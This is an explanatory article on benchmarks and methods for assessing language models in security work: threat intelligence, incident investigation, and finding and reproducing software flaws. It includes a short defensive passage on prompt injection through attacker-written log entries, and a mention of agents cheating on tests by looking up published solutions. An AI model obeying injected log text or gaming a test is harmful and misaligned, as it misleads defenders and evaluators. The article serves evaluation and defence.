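# Large language models in information security work: how their usefulness and risks are assessed

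## The security tasks given to language models and the ways of judging them

Information security means protecting computer systems and keeping their data secret from outsiders, unaltered, and available to the people who need it. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code in reply to a request. Security staff use these models to find flaws in software, investigate break-ins, write reports on attackers and draft an organisation's internal rules. The model often works as an agent, meaning that it uses tools, such as a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal. Attackers can use the same models, so researchers, AI companies and governments test both whether a security team can rely on the models' work and how much the models would help an intruder.

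### What goes in and what must come out

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. A model searching for one is given source code, a compiled program or a running system. It must locate the flaw and explain why it matters; stricter tests also require an input that triggers the flaw, or a repair. Schmidt, Kaiser and Spiekermann point out in *Language Models in Cybersecurity* that working conditions vary a lot. Reviewers of new code get small changes and have to answer quickly. Static testing, which analyses a program without running it, covers far more code but is less urgent. The report of a penetration test, a simulated attack made with the owner's permission, has to stay secret until the owner has reduced the risks. A company that cannot send its code to an outside provider may do better with a weaker model on its own hardware.

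Organisations usually know of more flaws than they have time to repair, so the next task is to rank them. The model takes a list of flaws and some facts about the organisation's systems, and produces an order of repair.

Investigating an alert means reconstructing what an intruder did from the traces left behind. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) give an agent this task with recordings of network traffic, copies of a computer's memory, suspicious files, phishing emails and logs. Triage is a shorter version of the task that involves deciding only whether an alert is real or false. The wording of a question can give away part of the answer. In a training exercise, the agent may be asked for the address behind a port scan (a probe for open services on a machine), which reveals that a scan took place. Jajodia and colleagues first ask whether there is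 any sign of a scan, though even that is more guidance than an analyst at work can count on.

Threat intelligence is collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one large technology company produces it. Analysts sort through incoming web articles, rejecting the useless ones and prioritising the rest. They then search for further sources on the same incident while drafting a report with technical traces, a timeline, the attacker's methods and advice on protection. One article typically takes them several hours. Many published tests use multiple-choice questions, which are not part of this work.

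Security policies are an organisation's written rules on matters such as who may have access to what, how fast to install updates and whom to call after a break-in. In drafting tasks, the model gets a standard and a description of the organisation, and has to produce policy text, a compliance checklist or the scope of an audit. *ReCon* (2026) lists all three among the tasks from earlier work. In checking tasks, the model gets existing policies and a list of controls, which are the security measures that a standard calls for. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, ask it to judge whether the policies cover each control fully, partially or not at all, to give the passages behind that verdict and to identify whatever is missing. For example, a policy that demands regular reviews of access rights but doesn't say who must do them or how often is relevant to the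 control but covers it only partially. Even full coverage describes only the documents, since an organisation may not follow its own rules.

### One flaw, from discovery to policy

The field's public catalogues are easiest to learn through an example, such as this invented one. A small firm sells a booking program to clinics. One of its programmers wrote a password into the source code, so every copy of the program accepts it and no clinic can change it. A researcher finds the password while reading the code with a model's help.

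The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types hosted by the US non-profit MITRE, lists this mistake as CWE-798, Use of Hard-coded Credentials. *New to CWE*, MITRE's introduction to the catalogue, uses it as its example. A CWE number identifies a kind of mistake, wherever it occurs. The particular instance in the booking program needs its own identifier, which comes from the list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), started in 1999.

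Authorised software suppliers, research groups and other bodies assign CVE numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the body whose remit fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. The researcher would normally tell the supplier privately and agree on how long to keep the flaw secret while the supplier prepares a fix, though the programme prescribes no disclosure policy. Under the rules, flaws that a supplier can fix independently of each other should get separate numbers, while ten products that share one piece of faulty code share one number. Any count of a model's findings that uses CVE numbers depends on these conventions.

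The next step is to give the flaw a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) runs from 0 to 10, and in its current versions 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". The booking flaw might get 9.8. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CVSS does not measure risk. The base score covers only a flaw's innate features, so a clinic that keeps its booking server off the internet may sensibly deal with a 7.5 in its public website before the 9.8. When a supplier withholds all details, NIST's staff assume the worst and enter a 10.0, so a model that predicts scores from descriptions is partly predicting the staff's scoring habits.

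NIST adds such scores to its National Vulnerability Database, along with the CWE type and the affected versions, but it no longer aims to do so for every flaw. The April 2026 version of NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* limits this work to flaws on the US government's list of those already exploited, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that an executive order defines as critical. This matters to anyone who builds a test from the database, because a flaw in a booking program for clinics, for example, could easily fall outside all three groups, and its record would then depend on what the supplier or another party provided.

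The supplier publishes a patch and an advisory. One clinic puts off the update, and some weeks later an intruder gets in. The clinic pays for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to alerts. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a post by David S for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how a central tool takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts, which analysts then triage. Here the alert concerns a long run of failed logins to staff accounts, followed by a successful one. It could be an attack, or a receptionist trying to remember a password after a holiday.

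The analyst decides that it is an attack and labels it with ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the catalogue's two main levels. A tactic is the reason for an action, here obtaining credentials, and a technique is the way of achieving it, here "brute force", or guessing passwords in bulk. MITRE builds the catalogue mainly from public incident reports and updates it twice a year, so very new behaviour may not have a label yet. Because the labels are shared, other clinics can compare the warning in this clinic's threat report with their own logs.

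The last step is to review the clinic's policy, which allows too many failed logins before an account locks and sets no deadline for critical updates. For this step, Oh, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis*, built a chain of agents that assigns an ATT&CK label to login records and then finds the policy clauses that should have helped. They tested it on a single simulated attack, which shows that the idea can work but not how often it would go wrong.

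### Why the same abilities serve attack and defence

In the story, a model that can spot the hard-coded password is useful to the supplier before the patch exists, and to the intruder at every clinic that has not installed it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the usual term, dual use, for attributes that can serve constructive or destructive purposes, and finds that no field shows them more clearly than information security. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive tasks with defensive ones: reconnaissance with threat intelligence, malware development with security tool development, and stealth with detection.

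The overlap between defensive and offensive uses varies by task. It is nearly total for finding flaws, where the difference lies in who finds them and what that person does next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders can use the same capability to find and patch a flaw first. Staying ahead of attackers is hard, because a patch protects only those who install it. Checking a policy against a standard is much less useful to an attacker, although a list of an organisation's gaps would still help one. Because of the overlap, people cite the same test score as proof of a model's usefulness and of its danger, but the score alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

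### Kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Much of the evidence on models' security abilities comes from benchmarks, but some questions require other methods.

- Question sets compare a model's answers with a key, and can answer whether the model knows the field's facts and can apply them to a short text.
- Hands-on tests put an agent in front of a contained puzzle with a hidden string to recover (capture the flag), a piece of real code or a simulated network (a cyber range), and can answer whether it completes a task under stated conditions.
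- Expert grading, in which specialists mark a model's reports or policies, can answer whether a professional would accept the work.
- Studies of people compare staff or novices who have a model with others who lack one, and can answer whether access changes what people get done.
- Field records of flaws reported and repaired in real software can answer whether an ability seen in tests leads to anything outside them.
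- Case reports from AI companies, security firms and governments can answer what attackers have tried with models, though not how often, because the attempts that nobody noticed are missing.

Hands-on tests are the hardest to run soundly. An agent with tools can use them to cheat, for example by looking up a published solution. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its own past test transcripts for such cases. Common standards are still new, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft of recommended practices until the end of March 2026.

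### Precision, recall, contamination and uplift

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the model found. If a program contains 20 flaws and a model reports 40, of which 10 are real, precision is 10/40, or 25%, and recall is 10/20, or 50%. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 33% in this example. Calculating recall requires knowing the total number of real flaws. Nobody knows that total for software in real use, so testers plant flaws or use old ones already on record.

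Precision also depends on how rare the real cases are. Suppose a model catches 90% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts. On a test set with 100 of each, it flags 90 real attacks and one harmless alert, a precision of about 99%. On a day at a busy security operations centre with 10 real attacks among 10,000 alerts, the same model flags 9 real attacks and about 100 harmless alerts, and its precision drops to about 8%.

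Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Security tests are very vulnerable to it because flaws, incidents and the solutions to training exercises are all public. One remedy is to use new material, as *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) does with questions about flaws published after the tested models had finished training. This works until the next generation of models trains on those questions. Jajodia and colleagues instead paraphrased old exercises and replaced revealing file names with neutral ones, which makes recall from memory less likely but doesn't rule it out. To measure the problem directly, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, also put their investigation questions to models without the tools needed to inspect the evidence, so that any correct answer had to be remembered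 or guessed.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. If 30% of a group of novices complete an exercise with a model's help and 20% of a similar group complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model's own score is a poor measure of uplift because people may ask the wrong things or disbelieve a correct answer, and an expert may gain nothing from a model that greatly helps a beginner. Uplift also depends on what the group without the model can use, since a model adds less for people who already have a search engine and good manuals.

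### A model and a tested system

These numbers depend on the test conditions as well as the model, so changing a rule can change the same model's score. Kassianik and colleagues tie each result to what they call an operating point: the model, the type of task, the cost limit, the tools and the scoring rule. In their set-up, an agent that exceeds its dollar budget fails the task, even if one more step would have solved it.

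Tools and scaffolding, the software around the model, matter at least as much. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that outsiders can use them to raise a model's capability considerably, for a fraction of what the model cost to build. Jajodia and colleagues deliberately kept their scaffolding minimal to compare the models themselves. That is fair for a comparison, but a model's failure in such a test is weak evidence that a well-equipped team using it would also fail.

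Test results also depend on safeguards, the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. On the attack puzzles of Kassianik and colleagues, a refusal counts as a failure, so a model that declined all of them would score zero whatever its skill. That score is accurate for a security team choosing a product, because the product would not do the job, but it is nearly meaningless for a government asking what happens if someone gets round the safeguards. The customer's account is also part of the system. Kassianik and colleagues ran several OpenAI models before and after their account had passed one of the company's verification checks, and list the runs separately. Their cost figures leave out the time an analyst spends reviewing the output, so a correct answer costs a security team more than the listed price.

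## Benchmarks of security knowledge and incident investigation

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions with known answers, without giving it tools or a budget. Having it work out from a company's logs what an intruder did is harder and more expensive. Models of the same generation can look expert when answering questions but mediocre when investigating, partly because of how the tests are scored.

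### Questions with an answer key

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) is a set of threat-intelligence tasks that several later benchmarks extend or borrow from. Its largest part is 2,500 multiple-choice questions about security catalogues, standards and known attackers. GPT-4o wrote most of them from web pages, mainly MITRE's, and people checked them. In another 1,000 items, the model must match the description of a flaw from the CVE list to a weakness type in the CWE catalogue. For 1,000 descriptions, it must also predict the CVSS severity score by choosing a value for each of eight properties, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether they need an account. A fixed formula then calculates the score from these values.

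Two much smaller tasks are closer to an analyst's work. In one, the model reads 60 descriptions of malware and lists the ATT&CK techniques they describe. In the other, it reads 50 published threat reports with the attacker's name removed and has to identify the attacker.

GPT-4 did best overall in 2024, scoring 71% on the multiple-choice questions, 72% on identifying weakness types and 52% on identifying attackers. In one crude mistake, it was given a report on APT41, a Chinese espionage group, and answered APT29, a Russian one, giving as its reason that APT29 worked for a state and had been active since 2012. Gemini 1.5 estimated severity most accurately, with an average error of 1.09 points. All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it.

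*CTIBench*, a Stanford AIMS Lab web page with the five models' answers, includes a question that every model got wrong. It asks which ATT&CK number belongs to "System Information Discovery". The options run from T1425 to T1428, and the right one is T1426, the number in ATT&CK's catalogue for mobile devices. The better-known number, T1082, is for ordinary computers and is not among the options. An analyst would look this up in seconds, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model would be useless to analysts.

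Another item describes a SonicWall product that lets a remote user in with an existing SSH key, a kind of login credential. Two of the five models chose CWE-798 (hard-coded credentials), the weakness in the clinics' booking program. The answer key lists CWE-1188 (insecure default settings), and CWE-798 earns no credit, though the one-sentence description fits both about equally well.

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *AthenaBench*, rebuilt the set to stop it going stale. A program now draws flaws and attack techniques from NIST's and MITRE's databases for any chosen period (for the flaws, January to July 2025) and drops duplicates. GPT-5 rewrites each technique's catalogue entry as a short story about an attack, so that a model cannot match it on wording alone. The new version also has 100 threat reports in place of 50, and a new task in which the model must pick ATT&CK's recommended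 countermeasures for an attack. The scores, in per cent:

| AthenaBench task (number of items) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge (3,000) | 78.7 | 92.0 | not tested |
| Weakness type of a flaw (2,000) | 63.1 | 71.6 | not tested |
| Severity of a flaw (2,000) | 84.7 | 85.4 | not tested |
| Attack technique (500) | 35.8 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Countermeasures (500) | 15.1 | 32.6 | 51.9 |
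| Name of the attacker (100) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 63.0 |

The severity scores are high mostly because of the scale used to calculate them. The average error is divided by 7.7, the range of severities in the data (2.3 to 10), and the result is subtracted from 1. GPT-5's score of 85.4% means it was off by 1.1 points on average, enough to rate a critical flaw as high. A program that always answered 6.15, the midpoint of the range, would score at least 50%.

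The higher scores with web search are poor evidence of better reasoning, because the model may have found the answers online. Alam and colleagues paraphrased the material to make direct look-up harder, but their sample threat report keeps the names of the malware, which are likely to lead to articles that name the group. In their example from the countermeasures task, the model cites a page of the ATT&CK catalogue, which also supplied the answer key. The scores are still a fair measure of usefulness, since analysts work this way too.

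GPT-5 also wrote the multiple-choice questions on which it was tested. Human reviewers checked only the questions that GPT-5 or Gemini Pro got wrong, and removed 279 of them. A faulty question would have stayed in if both models' answers matched the key.

Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) built *CyberCertBench* from practice questions for industry certificates, because they wanted questions that human professionals face. They collected the questions from public exam-preparation websites and checked the answers by hand. The pass mark in such exams is typically about 80%. The best models reached it on Cisco's questions about general networking and security, but no model got above 62.4% on questions about configuring Fortinet's products. On the 53 questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial control systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%, and one more wrong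 answer would have put it below 80%.

The questions were already on public websites, so memorization may partly explain the high scores. The low scores are more reliable, though the checking may have missed a few wrong answer keys. For someone who runs a factory's control systems, a model's fluency about general security is a poor guide to whether it knows the standard the factory has to meet.

### Questions with a library attached

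*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), formerly CTIArena, is a benchmark that tests how well models use information they look up. Its 1,860 questions cover nine tasks and draw on CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, another MITRE catalogue of attack patterns, and threat reports from 35 sources. Ten models answered the questions. In most tasks, they answered first from memory, then with passages from a simple similarity search, and then with passages from a search designed for the task.

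In matching an entry in one catalogue to an entry in another, the average score was 4.5% from memory, about 65% with the simple search and 97% with the tailored one. In the tailored search, the model first restates the description in the target catalogue's vocabulary, which is enough to put the right entry near the top of the results.

Search can also make results worse. GPT-5 identified the ATT&CK techniques in passages from threat reports with an F1 score of 0.83 from memory, 0.74 with the simple search and 0.90 with the tailored one. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to wrongly retrieved entries that go straight into the answer. Questions that require several reports stayed difficult even with the tailored search, with scores around 55%, partly because security companies use different names for the same attackers, such as APT29, Cozy Bear and Nobelium for one group.

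AthenaBench and CTIConnect both tested GPT-5, without search, on naming a flaw's weakness type from its description. It scored 71.6% in AthenaBench and 15% in CTIConnect. Since the model is the same, most of the gap must come from the choice of flaws, the wording of the questions or the grading. A security team that read only one of the two papers could badly misjudge how much the model needs a search tool.

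### CyberSOCEval and its scoring rule

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, gave models evidence to read before they answered. For the malware-analysis part, the team ran malicious Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does, and produced 609 questions about the logs. The threat-intelligence part has 588 questions on 45 published reports, which the model receives as page images. Security experts checked every question, but Meta's Llama models drafted most of them, which may give Llama models a small advantage.

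A question can have several correct options, and the model scores only if it selects all of them and no others. Suppose A, C and D are correct and the model picks A and C. Under this exact-match rule it gets 0. Deason and colleagues also report a Jaccard score, which is the number of options that appear in both the answer and the key, divided by the number that appear in either. Here A and C appear in both, and A, C and D appear in at least one, so the score is 2/3. If the question has six options, though, a model that knows nothing can get a Jaccard score of 3/6 by selecting them all.

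Exact-match scoring can give a low score to a model with fairly good judgement. The malware questions have about nine options each. A model that judged each option separately and was right 90% of the time would get all nine right on only 39% of the questions (0.9⁹). An analyst would find something missing or wrong in most answers from a model that scored 30%, but the model may still have judged most of the individual options correctly.

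Models from 2025 scored 23 to 34% on malware analysis and 43 to 53% on threat-intelligence reasoning, where random guessing would score about 0.6% and 1.7%, respectively. Some sources still cite a lower range for malware analysis, about 15 to 28%, from before October 2025, when the team fixed a bug in the benchmark's code that Microsoft researchers had reported.

Cutting the sandbox logs down to their most important fields barely changed the scores, so a cheaper model with a smaller context window loses little. On threat reports, the models scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher when they received the extracted text instead of page images. There were exceptions. One question depends on a picture of a social media post, and all six models answered it correctly from the page images, but only three did when they also had the text. The other three seem to have relied on the text and neglected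 the picture.

Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, did not outperform other models as they do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that these models had too little training on security problems, which was a reasonable guess about the models they had. Claude 4 and GPT-5 came out too late to be tested, and the models in the paper are now several generations old, so its scores do not show that current models cannot read a malware log.

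### Memory and multiple choice

If a model saw the test questions or the underlying facts during training, it should do better on older material than on newer material. Alam and colleagues checked this in CTIBench. When identifying weakness types, four of the five models did slightly worse on flaws from 2021 than on flaws from 2024, the opposite of what such exposure would produce. When naming attackers, GPT-4 was correct on 18 of 31 reports (58%) from before the end of its training data and 8 of 19 later ones (42%). This gap is consistent with memorization, which is how Alam and colleagues interpret it, but with so few reports it could easily be chance.

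Contamination raises scores and exact-match grading lowers them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. A ranking of models is slightly more reliable than the scores themselves, but only if the models are equally contaminated, and an old test is usually more likely to be in a newer model's training data.

Guessing inflates scores on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25% on average, and one that can always rule out two wrong options gets 50%. More importantly, the model only has to recognise the right answer, not produce it. Alam and colleagues found that telling models to reason before choosing an option in CTIBench did not consistently improve scores, and they suspect that the questions mostly test memory. Large question banks such as SecBench have the same limitation.

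Deason and colleagues chose multiple choice because it makes results repeatable, but they warn against reading a score as the accuracy an organisation would see in use. Drawing on the work of Chen and colleagues on analysts' reports, the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) concludes that scores on structured tests do not predict performance on open-ended analysis.

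### Reconstructing an incident from logs

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) does not give the model a list of answers to choose from. It uses logs from eight simulated attacks, each modelled on a real one, against Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. The logs fill 57 tables, which include records of sign-ins and emails. The agent gets no description of the tables, so it has to work out their layout and find the evidence by writing database queries, within a limit of 25 steps.

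The questions come from a graph that links each alert in an incident to the things it mentions, such as an account, a file or an internet address. Two alerts that mention the same thing are connected through it. To make a question, the team picks two alerts, uses one as the background and takes the answer from something the other mentions. A language model then words the question. To answer it, the agent has to follow the chain between the two alerts, much as an analyst would. This produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test.

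A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that contains the finding from one step earlier in the chain earns 0.4, and one with the finding from two steps earlier earns 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4). Partial credit is sensible because an incomplete investigation is still useful to an analyst, but it can raise the average score above the share of questions solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest with 0.606, so it fully answered at most 60.6% of the questions and probably fewer. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and the older GPT-4o 0.293. Results also varied a lot by incident. The best score was 0.825 on a case of email fraud and account takeover, and 0.506 on a long intrusion that began with phishing.

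Agents had much of their trouble with the database, where they guessed wrongly at how the tables were organised and wrote queries that failed. Models whose queries worked more often also scored higher (the correlation across models was 0.86). A security team could probably prevent some of these failures by giving the agent a description of its tables. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.39 when it could consult lessons and examples from earlier investigations. It reached 0.563 with worked examples and up to three tries per question, but that set-up used the answer key to decide when to retry, which would not be possible in a real incident.

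Wu and colleagues also varied the evidence available to the model. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with all the logs, 0.213 without the alerts, and 0.459 with only the alerts. Having no alerts is like facing an attack that has slipped past the company's detection products. The differences arise partly because the questions come from the alerts. The drop without alerts still matters for threat hunting, the search for intruders whom no alert has revealed, because an agent that mainly follows up on alerts would be poorly suited to it.

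Two benchmarks test threat hunting directly. The Cyber Defense Benchmark, which Kassianik and colleagues list among recent work, has an agent run an open-ended search of raw Windows event logs. CyberTeam breaks the hunt into a workflow in which the model calls a series of prepared functions. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) classes CyberTeam's tasks as open-ended decisions, in contrast to CTIBench's multiple choice. Because the prepared functions spare the model the kind of query-writing that caused so much trouble in ExCyTIn-Bench, a good result on CyberTeam would show that it can choose the next step, while a good result on raw logs would also require it to find the evidence.

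*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did not require models to search the logs, but they still struggled. The team ran 29 attack scenarios and cut the logs into 216 pieces, each containing related entries from the computer, the application and the network. For each piece, the model has to decide whether the attack was still in preparation, under way or already successful, or answer that the evidence is insufficient.

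For example, an application log might show a web request containing a command to read a server's list of accounts, with a reply code meaning "OK". This does not prove that the attack worked, because the server could have returned an ordinary page. The attack succeeded if the server's system log shows that the command ran and the network record shows the list being sent outside the network. An analyst needs to know whether the attack succeeded, because a successful attack requires an urgent response, while a failed attempt only needs to be recorded.

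The best of eight models got 44.44% right, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models also had to explain their answers and cite the supporting log entries, which Wang and colleagues compared with a chain of reasoning that people had confirmed. The best reasoning score was 54.87%, and some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, so checking only a model's conclusion can miss errors in its work. However, the labels depend partly on definitions, and a model might draw the line between "under way" and "successful" slightly differently without misunderstanding the attack.

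None of these tests covers the decision about how to respond to an incident. Deason and colleagues would like to add a test of this, but they say it is difficult because the right response depends on the organisation. For example, disconnecting a server may be correct at a bank but dangerous in a hospital. A fair test would have to give the model the organisation's rules and priorities in enough detail to follow, and experts would have to agree on what counts as following them.

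### What an investigation costs

Models from 2026 did much better on an older exercise. Kassianik and colleagues tested them on Boss of the SOC, a public contest that the software company Splunk released in 2017. The agent searches a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection, and loses points for using hints. Claude Opus 4.8 got 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

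The 94% here is not comparable to the 61% in ExCyTIn-Bench. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent received background from earlier parts of the case, so it was mostly continuing an investigation rather than starting one. The answers have also been public for years, and even without tools the models answered a substantial number of the questions, some models more than others. The high scores are good evidence that current agents can work with this kind of log, but weak evidence of how often an agent would solve a new case.

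The study adds a measure of cost, which includes both the model's fees and paid services such as web searches. Each attempt at a question had a spending limit of $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $2.98 per 1,000 points, while GPT-5.5 cost $6.76 and scored lower, earning 81.0% of the points.

Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, from $2.10 to $4.20 also did little, raising its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. It made 4,938 tool calls with the larger budget, against 603 for Claude Opus 4.8. On Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag puzzles that test attacking skills, the same model's score rose from 76.1% to 86.4% when its limit increased from $0.80 to $2.10. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra computing helps with attack tasks, while investigation depends on choosing searches well.

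That may be right, but the attack figures cover budgets up to $2.10 and the investigation figures start there. If the ranges matched, the flat part of the curve might appear in both. Some investigations may also be short and successful because the answers were in the model's training data, so it needed few searches. Repeating the study on unpublished logs would show whether this is the case.

Despite these doubts, a security operations centre should compare products by cost per solved case on its own logs, because it runs investigations all day. It should not assume that a bigger budget will make up for an agent's poor searching.

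### Logs that the attacker has partly written

Attackers can put text of their choosing into a system's logs, because logs record the account names people type, the web addresses they request and the subject lines of their emails. Ordinary log software only stores this text, but a language model reads it just as it reads its instructions and has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. The text could therefore change what the model does, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

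The text can mislead a model without instructing it to do damage, for example by passing off an intrusion as planned maintenance. Such an entry might also fool a tired analyst, but an analyst knows that a line in a log has no authority to close the case, and a model may not always treat it that way. If the agent only drafts a summary, a person may still catch the error, but an agent that can dismiss alerts or disable accounts may cause harm before anyone has read anything.

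High scores on these benchmarks don't show that a model can resist such text. Splunk released its logs in 2017, when intruders had no reason to write for a language model, and the attacks in ExCyTIn-Bench re-enact earlier campaigns. Alam and colleagues note that AthenaBench does not cover robustness against an adversary. Wu and colleagues raise a related worry that publishing their benchmark could help attackers study how agents investigate and learn to avoid them.

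## Benchmarks of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws

A claim that a model is "good at finding vulnerabilities" can rest on any of four tasks, which differ a lot in difficulty.

- In labelling, the model reads a piece of code, usually a single function, and answers whether it is flawed. Testers compare the answer with a label in a dataset. A high score would let a defender scan a lot of code cheaply, provided that false alarms stay rare.
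- In finding, the model gets a whole program and no hint. It has to produce evidence of a flaw, normally an input that makes the program fail. A high score would mean that a defender could hope to fix flaws before an attacker discovers them.
- In reproducing, the model also gets a description of a known flaw and must write an input that triggers it. Testers run the input on the program before and after the repair, and it must cause a failure only before. A defender could use a model that does this well to confirm incoming bug reports.
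- In repairing, the model changes the code. Testers check that the program still builds, that the triggering input has stopped working and, in the better benchmarks, that the program still passes its developers' own tests. A high score would help a defender with a backlog of known flaws.

Predicting a flaw's severity from its description, as in CTIBench, involves no code and is poor evidence of skill at any of these.

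### How labelling datasets overstated performance

Training a model to recognize flawed code takes thousands of labeled examples, so researchers collected them automatically from public fixes. BigVul and similar datasets labeled a function as flawed if a security fix had changed it. But developers often tidy up surrounding code in the same change, so functions that were only tidied up were labeled as flawed too.

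*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) combines an earlier team's checks of labels that mark functions as flawed with new checks on samples of 50 functions per dataset. In BigVul, only 25% of the functions labelled as flawed were actually flawed. The figure was 60% for DiverseVul, the most accurate of the automatically labelled datasets, and 24% for CodeXGLUE, even though people had helped to label it. SVEN, which experts had checked function by function, reached 94% but contained only about 1,600 functions.

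In these datasets, the training data could also reveal test answers. In BigVul, 12.7% of the flawed functions in the test set were exact copies of functions in the training set, and in CVEfixes 18.9% were. Because the data were usually split at random, a model could also be trained on later code and tested on earlier code.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to remove these faults. They merged four older datasets and deleted the duplicates. They label a function as flawed only if the repair changed no other function, or if the flaw's entry in NIST's database points to it. The oldest 80% of the data is for training and the newest 10% for testing. PrimeVul has 6,968 flawed functions and 228,800 clean ones. In samples, 86% to 92% of the "flawed" labels were correct.

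StarCoder2, an open-weight model for code, had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. People usually quote the 3.09%, but it slightly exaggerates the fall because the model had trained on BigVul in both cases. After training on PrimeVul, it scored 18.05%. Flawed functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, at under 3% of the test portion, which lowers precision (and so F1) even for an equally skilled model. Allowing for these differences, most of the BigVul score was still illusory. The model's accuracy on PrimeVul was 97.09%, slightly below the 97.3% that a program would get by calling every function clean.

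A harder test paired flawed functions with their repaired versions, which shared at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2 labelled both functions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and labelled both as free of flaws in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, even when it reasoned step by step.

Those models are old now, but labelling isolated code is still difficult. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that general-purpose models struggled to label incomplete code, and that the larger ones missed many flaws. This is partly because whether a function is dangerous often depends on what the rest of the program passes to it. A human reviewer would open the other files to check. A poor labelling score is therefore weak evidence that an agent that can read the whole program would fail.

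### 585 alarms for 90 flaws

Even a much better labelling tool could produce mostly false alarms, because flaws are rare. Suppose 100 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed. A tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean functions would report 90 real flaws and 495 false alarms, a precision of about 15% (90/585). If a reviewer needs half an hour per report, the false alarms would take about 250 hours to check.

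Ding and colleagues therefore proposed capping false alarms at 0.5% of clean code and measuring how many flaws a model misses. In the example, the cap would allow about 50 false alarms. StarCoder2 missed about 90% of flaws under this cap, so it would find roughly 10 of the 100.

Executable checks require the tool to supply an input that triggers each flaw it reports. A computer runs the input and, if nothing happens, discards the report before anyone reads it. The 495 false alarms still use computing time, but hardly any of the reviewer's time. The check also lowers recall. If the tool can write a working input for only 60 of the 90 real flaws it reports, the other 30 are discarded as well.

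Most benchmarks detect failures automatically with sanitizers, which are checks that developers build into a test copy of a program. A sanitizer stops the program with an error report when the program misuses memory, for example by reading past the end of a list.

### CyberGym and SEC-bench

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and records the ones that cause failures. The agent gets the code from before the repair, typically almost 400,000 lines, and a description of the flaw with a median length of 24 words, which usually gives the kind of flaw and its rough location. The agent can try out inputs and see the results. According to an earlier study cited in the paper, human experts need about five hours for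 a task like this.

In the first results, from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full set, at 17.9%. On a random subset of 300 flaws, GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given the description and 3.5% without it.

Scores then rose quickly. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. In August, Fudan University's agent Whitzard reproduced 1,374 of the 1,507 flaws (91.2%) and ranked second on the leaderboard, according to *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*, Wang's (2026) report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. An earlier version had scored 68.9%. Whitzard uses a single model, and the software around it runs the program to find out such things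 as which parts of the code an input can reach, then uses the results to limit where the model searches. Two weeks later, the security company TrendAI (2026) announced a score of 97% for its own agent. With scores so close to the maximum, depthfirst argues that the industry should move on from CyberGym's main level.

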